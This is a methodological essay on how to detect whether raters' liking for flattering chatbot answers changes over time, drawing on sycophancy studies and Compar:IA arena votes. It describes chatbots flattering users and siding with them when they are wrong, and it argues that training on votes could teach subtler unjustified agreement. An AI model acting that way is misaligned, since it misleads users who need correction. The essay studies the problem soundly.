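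Raters' idea of neutral may also change. If a saved plain answer comes to feel cold, more people may choose the flattering one. If the same people judge the same texts differently, their taste has changed, and researchers shouldn't correct for it. A third saved answer that criticizes the user would help researchers describe the change. If plain answers have come to feel cold, the plain answer should lose votes to both others. If people have come to like flattery more, the flattering answer should gain votes against both, and the vote split between the plain and critical answers should stay the same.

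### Flattery in a dated style

A saved answer from 2023 contains both compliments and the stock phrases of its time. Raters who have grown tired of those phrases may mark the answer down for reasons other than flattery. The invented scores below show how this can mislead.

| Answer | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering, stock chatbot style | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Not flattering, stock chatbot style | 5.5 | 4.5 |
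| Flattering, everyday prose | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Not flattering, everyday prose | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A researcher who compared only the flattering answer in stock style with the unflattering one in everyday prose would see the preference fall from +0.5 to −0.5. Comparing all four answers would show that flattery is still worth half a point in either style and that raters have turned against the stock style.

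Researchers could vary flattery and chatbot style separately, as Sun and Wang did with compliments and agreement. If raters liked flattery more in one style than in the other, the researchers would have to report a separate preference for each style, because an average would not describe either one accurately.

Some compliments are hard to separate from style. "Great question!" is both praise and a well-known sign of a chatbot, so rewriting it in everyday prose may remove the compliment. More specific praise, such as "Your second paragraph explains the delay clearly", is easier to preserve in a rewrite. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish praise for the person, for the thinking and for the result. Raters could tire of being called brilliant long before they tire of hearing that an argument is strong, so a study needs examples of each kind of praise.

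### What raters have read in the news

People who have read about sycophantic chatbots may guess what an experiment is about and rate answers in the way that seems sensible. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It could lower the ratings of flattering answers even if people enjoyed them as much as before.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they know about the flattery. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group read the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

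The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and their stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The longer warning also lowered the rated quality of the replies by 0.14 standard deviations. This is a small effect, but the preference for affirmation in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was only about a third of a standard deviation. If a warning lowered the ratings of an affirming chatbot by 0.14 and did not change those of a critical one, it would remove about two fifths of a preference of that size.

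The warnings had no detectable effect on how understood and cared for people felt, how far they thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The data exclude all but a very small effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair the conflict. But either sycophancy warning could have made people less sure of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting. It therefore seems possible for publicity to lower a chatbot's ratings while changing its influence on people much less.

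The experiment can't show whether the lower ratings came from a demand effect or a sincere loss of trust. It also didn't include a less sycophantic chatbot for comparison, so it measured opinions of a sycophantic chatbot rather than a preference for one.

To find out how many raters guess the aim, researchers can ask them after the vote what they thought the study was about. Asking earlier would draw attention to flattery. Researchers should then report how many raters guessed correctly in each wave and give the results with and without them. Leaving these raters out altogether would be a mistake, because the people who notice flattery may be those who most dislike it.

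It also helps when participants' choices have consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out some participants' requests for the same chatbot, so people who answered only to impress the researchers could end up without the chatbot they preferred. The researchers also recorded which participants named sycophancy or flattery as a downside of AI tools. The chatbots' effect on decisions did not differ significantly between these participants and the rest. This fits the idea that people can know about flattery and still respond to it, although they may also return to a flattering chatbot because it is useful.

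### Different raters

Imagine that raters who don't know about AI flattery choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, and that raters who do know choose it 45% of the time. If the share of aware raters rises from 40% to 70%, the overall percentage falls:

$$0.6 \times 62 + 0.4 \times 45 = 55.2$$

$$0.3 \times 62 + 0.7 \times 45 = 50.1$$

The total drops by 5.1 points, although neither group's preference has changed. As with recognition of AI style, the drop is a pool change if aware newcomers replaced unaware raters, and a taste change if existing raters learned about flattery.

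Analysts can correct for newcomers by counting each group at its original share, which brings the second total back to 55.2%. But if the same raters had learned about flattery, this reweighting would hide a real change of taste. Analysts should therefore reweight by characteristics that using chatbots can't change, such as age or first language. These may miss other differences, such as those between hobbyists and office workers.

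A returning panel, in which the same people judge the answers again, distinguishes the two cases more directly. But people are often inconsistent even when their tastes haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared the same two answers in two sessions and favored the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had called one answer much better in the first session, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

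*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person scored identical answers differently. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In 57% of these cases, the content gave people no real basis for a stable opinion, as with an exchange of greetings. In 32%, people could reasonably judge the answer in several ways. Only one case looked like a real change of preference. A panel member who switches from the flattering answer to the plain one may therefore not have changed their taste.

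Random inconsistency also makes real changes look smaller. Suppose each rater has a lasting preference for or against flattery and votes accordingly with probability $c$. A rater gives the same verdict twice with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $c$ is 0.8. If 60% of raters prefer flattery, the flattering answer gets 56% of the votes, because $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. If only 50% prefer it later, it gets 50% of the votes, so a ten-point change in taste shows up as a six-point change in votes.

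Panels also lose some members, and those who stay may work out what the study is about. Researchers can check for both problems by recruiting a fresh group in the same way for each wave. If the returning and fresh raters give similar answers, neither problem is likely to be serious.

### Adding the date to the voting model

A style coefficient describes how much voters reward a feature on average over the whole period. To find out whether the reward changes, an analyst can add the date:

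$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \text{ wins}) = b_A - b_B + \sum_f (g_f + d_f\,t)\,\Delta_f$$

Here $t$ is the time in years since the first vote, $g_f$ is the reward for feature $f$ at the start, and $d_f$ is the change in that reward per year. For compliments, $\Delta_f$ could be 1 if only answer A contains one, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If $g_f$ is 0.20 and the models are equally strong, the answer with the compliment wins 55% of the votes at first. If $d_f$ is −0.10, the reward falls to zero after two years and that answer wins 50%. A straight line would poorly fit a sudden change in taste after a scandal, so the analyst could add a term that applies only to votes after April 2025.

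The estimate of $d_f$ shows a change in taste only if the same kinds of people vote throughout, the feature keeps the same meaning, and the model strengths $b_A$ and $b_B$ stay constant, which requires frozen models. Even then, if voters gradually turn against a model that compliments users in nearly every answer, the estimate becomes more negative because the model's constant strength can't account for the decline. But voters may have turned against the model because its knowledge or style is out of date, rather than because of its compliments. The analyst can reduce this problem by also letting the rewards for length, formatting and a recent release date change over time.

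*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version of this idea for training. It lets the whole reward for an answer depend on the date and gives older votes less weight. If the weight shrinks by a tenth each month, a vote counts for about 28% as much as one cast a year later. In the paper's tests, this method did better than ordinary training when preferences drifted and about as well when they did not.

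The drift in those tests was artificial. Son and colleagues produced it by switching between reward models, for instance, or between the opinions of different groups. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides evidence from people who answered moral questions over several sessions. For one group of participants, AI models trained on answers from a single session became significantly worse at predicting later answers in three of four tests. People's earlier judgments can evidently go out of date, though moral choices may change differently from tastes in chatbot prose.

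Giving less weight to old votes keeps a chatbot up to date, but it doesn't show why the votes changed. If schoolchildren replaced programmers as the voters on an arena, the method would adapt to the schoolchildren just as it would to programmers who had changed their minds.

### Experience and the calendar

A person's taste could change because they have read more chatbot answers or because of something that affects everyone at the same time, such as a scandal. It is hard to separate these causes within one person, because experience and the date advance together. Suppose someone reads $k$ answers a month, each answer changes their rating of flattery by $u$, and news and other outside events change it by $v$ a month. The total monthly change is

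$$ku + v$$

If this person's rating falls by 0.1 points a month, the whole fall could come from repetition, from the news or from any mixture of the two. More months of data won't separate the two causes if the person keeps reading at the same rate. Changes in that rate help somewhat, but people may read less because they are already fed up.

Researchers can also compare people with different amounts of experience on the same date. Chen and colleagues found that within the same calendar month, voters who had voted at least ten times before were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. But frequent voters may have been strict from the start, and arena votes are a poor measure of how much chatbot prose someone has read elsewhere. Researchers could separate the causes by randomly assigning people to read more or less chatbot prose and testing everyone on the same dates.

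### How many votes a study needs

Small samples can't reliably detect modest changes in taste. Suppose the share of raters who choose the flattering answer falls from 55% to 50%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall with the usual 5% significance test. The number of independent votes they need in each wave is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

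The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the change. The second bracket measures how much individual votes vary, and the denominator is the square of the change. Researchers would need about 9,700 votes per wave to detect a fall from 55% to 53%.

Researchers learn less from ten votes by one person than from one vote each by ten people. If the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, collecting ten votes from each person would raise the number needed to about 2,960 votes per wave, cast by 296 people. Detecting a five-point difference between the changes in two equally large groups, such as heavy and light users, takes about four times as many votes as detecting a five-point change overall.

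A returning panel needs fewer people because each person's later choice is compared with their own earlier one. If 32% of people change their choice between waves, as in the 75 repeated comparisons, about 1,000 people judging one pair in each wave would be enough to detect a fall from 55% to 50%. More people would probably change their choice over several years than between two sessions of one study, which would raise the number needed back towards 1,560.

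### A possible test on French votes

Compar:IA's votes come close to what such a test requires. The site opened to the public in October 2024, about six months before the GPT-4o update (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The July 2026 release that Zilinskas and colleagues used includes dated votes and the full text of the answers.

An analyst could start with the 72% of votes in which the site paired two models at random, leaving out the 19% in which visitors chose the models themselves. The analyst would then keep only frozen models that voters judged both before and after April 2025. A language model would label the compliments and agreement in each answer without seeing the date of the vote. The same version should label every answer, so that changes in labeling aren't mistaken for changes in taste.

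Tools already exist for measuring praise and sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a language model to label praise sentence by sentence. Its labels matched human labels (kappa 0.69) about as well as two people's labels matched each other (kappa 0.62). Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first checks whether the user's claim is valid, so it can distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy. It matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 examples. French speakers would have to check both tools on the site's own conversations.

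The voting model would then estimate separate changes over time for compliments, justified agreement, unjustified agreement, length and formatting. The analyst could repeat the test with made-up dates for the scandal. If the reward for compliments appeared to drop just as sharply in January 2026 as in April 2025, the scandal would be an unlikely explanation for the April drop.

The early months may not provide enough votes. If one contest in ten pairs an answer that contains a compliment with one that doesn't, the analyst needs about 21,700 votes from each period to obtain 1,560 useful ones from random pairs. If the 137,293 votes were spread evenly over the site's first 21 months, about 39,000 would come from before the update. But the site probably had fewer visitors at first, and restricting the analysis to frozen models would remove many of those votes.

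The site and its visitors also changed. Pix, a French online platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added Compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site this way in 2026. Other visitors come through workshops that encourage them to discuss answers critically. Later voters may therefore be more likely to be students in a lesson about AI. Since the release doesn't identify users or sessions, the analyst couldn't tell these newcomers from returning voters whose tastes had changed.

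The team also rebuilt the website and added a public ranking in November 2025. After each vote, the site displays an estimate of the electricity each model used, which depends partly on the length of its answer. Regular visitors might learn to favor shorter answers, which could make them less likely to vote for flattering ones, since compliments add words. Before publishing the data, the site removes about 5% of conversations because they seem to contain personal information. These may include many conversations about health and relationships, in which people are especially likely to seek validation.

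A clear fall in the reward for compliments would still show that Compar:IA's votes had shifted away from compliments, but not whether individual voters had changed their minds or whether the scandal was responsible.

### From compliments to agreement

Voters could come to dislike compliments but still like validation. In the voting model, suppose that a compliment adds 0.2 to an answer's log odds of winning in the first year but subtracts 0.2 three years later, while validation adds 0.3 throughout. At first, an answer with both does best, with a total of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for validation alone. Three years later, the answer with both gets 0.1 and validation alone still gets 0.3.

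A study that compared only answers containing both compliments and validation with answers containing neither would show sycophancy preference falling from 0.5 to 0.1, even if raters still rewarded validation exactly as much as before. A chatbot trained on the later votes would learn to drop its compliments but keep siding with the user, which is harder to notice.

This shift is an inference, because no study described here has trained chatbots on earlier and later votes and compared their behavior, but several findings make it plausible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviors within language models, so training might reduce one and leave the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters' preference for the more agreeable answer was largest, at 23.4 points, when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.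 Compliments can also make people suspicious of agreement that they would trust in a neutral tone, so removing the compliments could make the agreement more persuasive.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In Community Alignment, the same kind of invalid claim produced a difference of −2.3 points, so some raters, under some instructions, don't reward unjustified agreement. In the model that Kirk and colleagues adjusted, warmth and sycophancy rose together. If they are linked in other models too, training against gushing compliments might also reduce unwarranted agreement. The coverage of GPT-4o also described it endorsing impulsive decisions, and raters who read that may have learned to watch for validation as well as praise.

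Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if raters mostly reward agreement when users are right, a chatbot could learn from their votes to agree in general. In a separate experiment, they trained a small language model with scores from an automated judge. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The effect was modest, and because the scores came from a machine, it is only indirect evidence about training on human votes.

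To keep one form of sycophancy from replacing another, developers would have to measure compliments and unjustified agreement separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often users' claims in the training data are valid, then reweighting the data so that training doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correction. Developers could also test whether voters have turned against compliments but not unjustified agreement by training one reward model on early votes and another on late ones, then having both score the same saved answers. If voters have changed in this way, the later model should score compliments lower than the earlier one does but still favor answers that wrongly side with the user.
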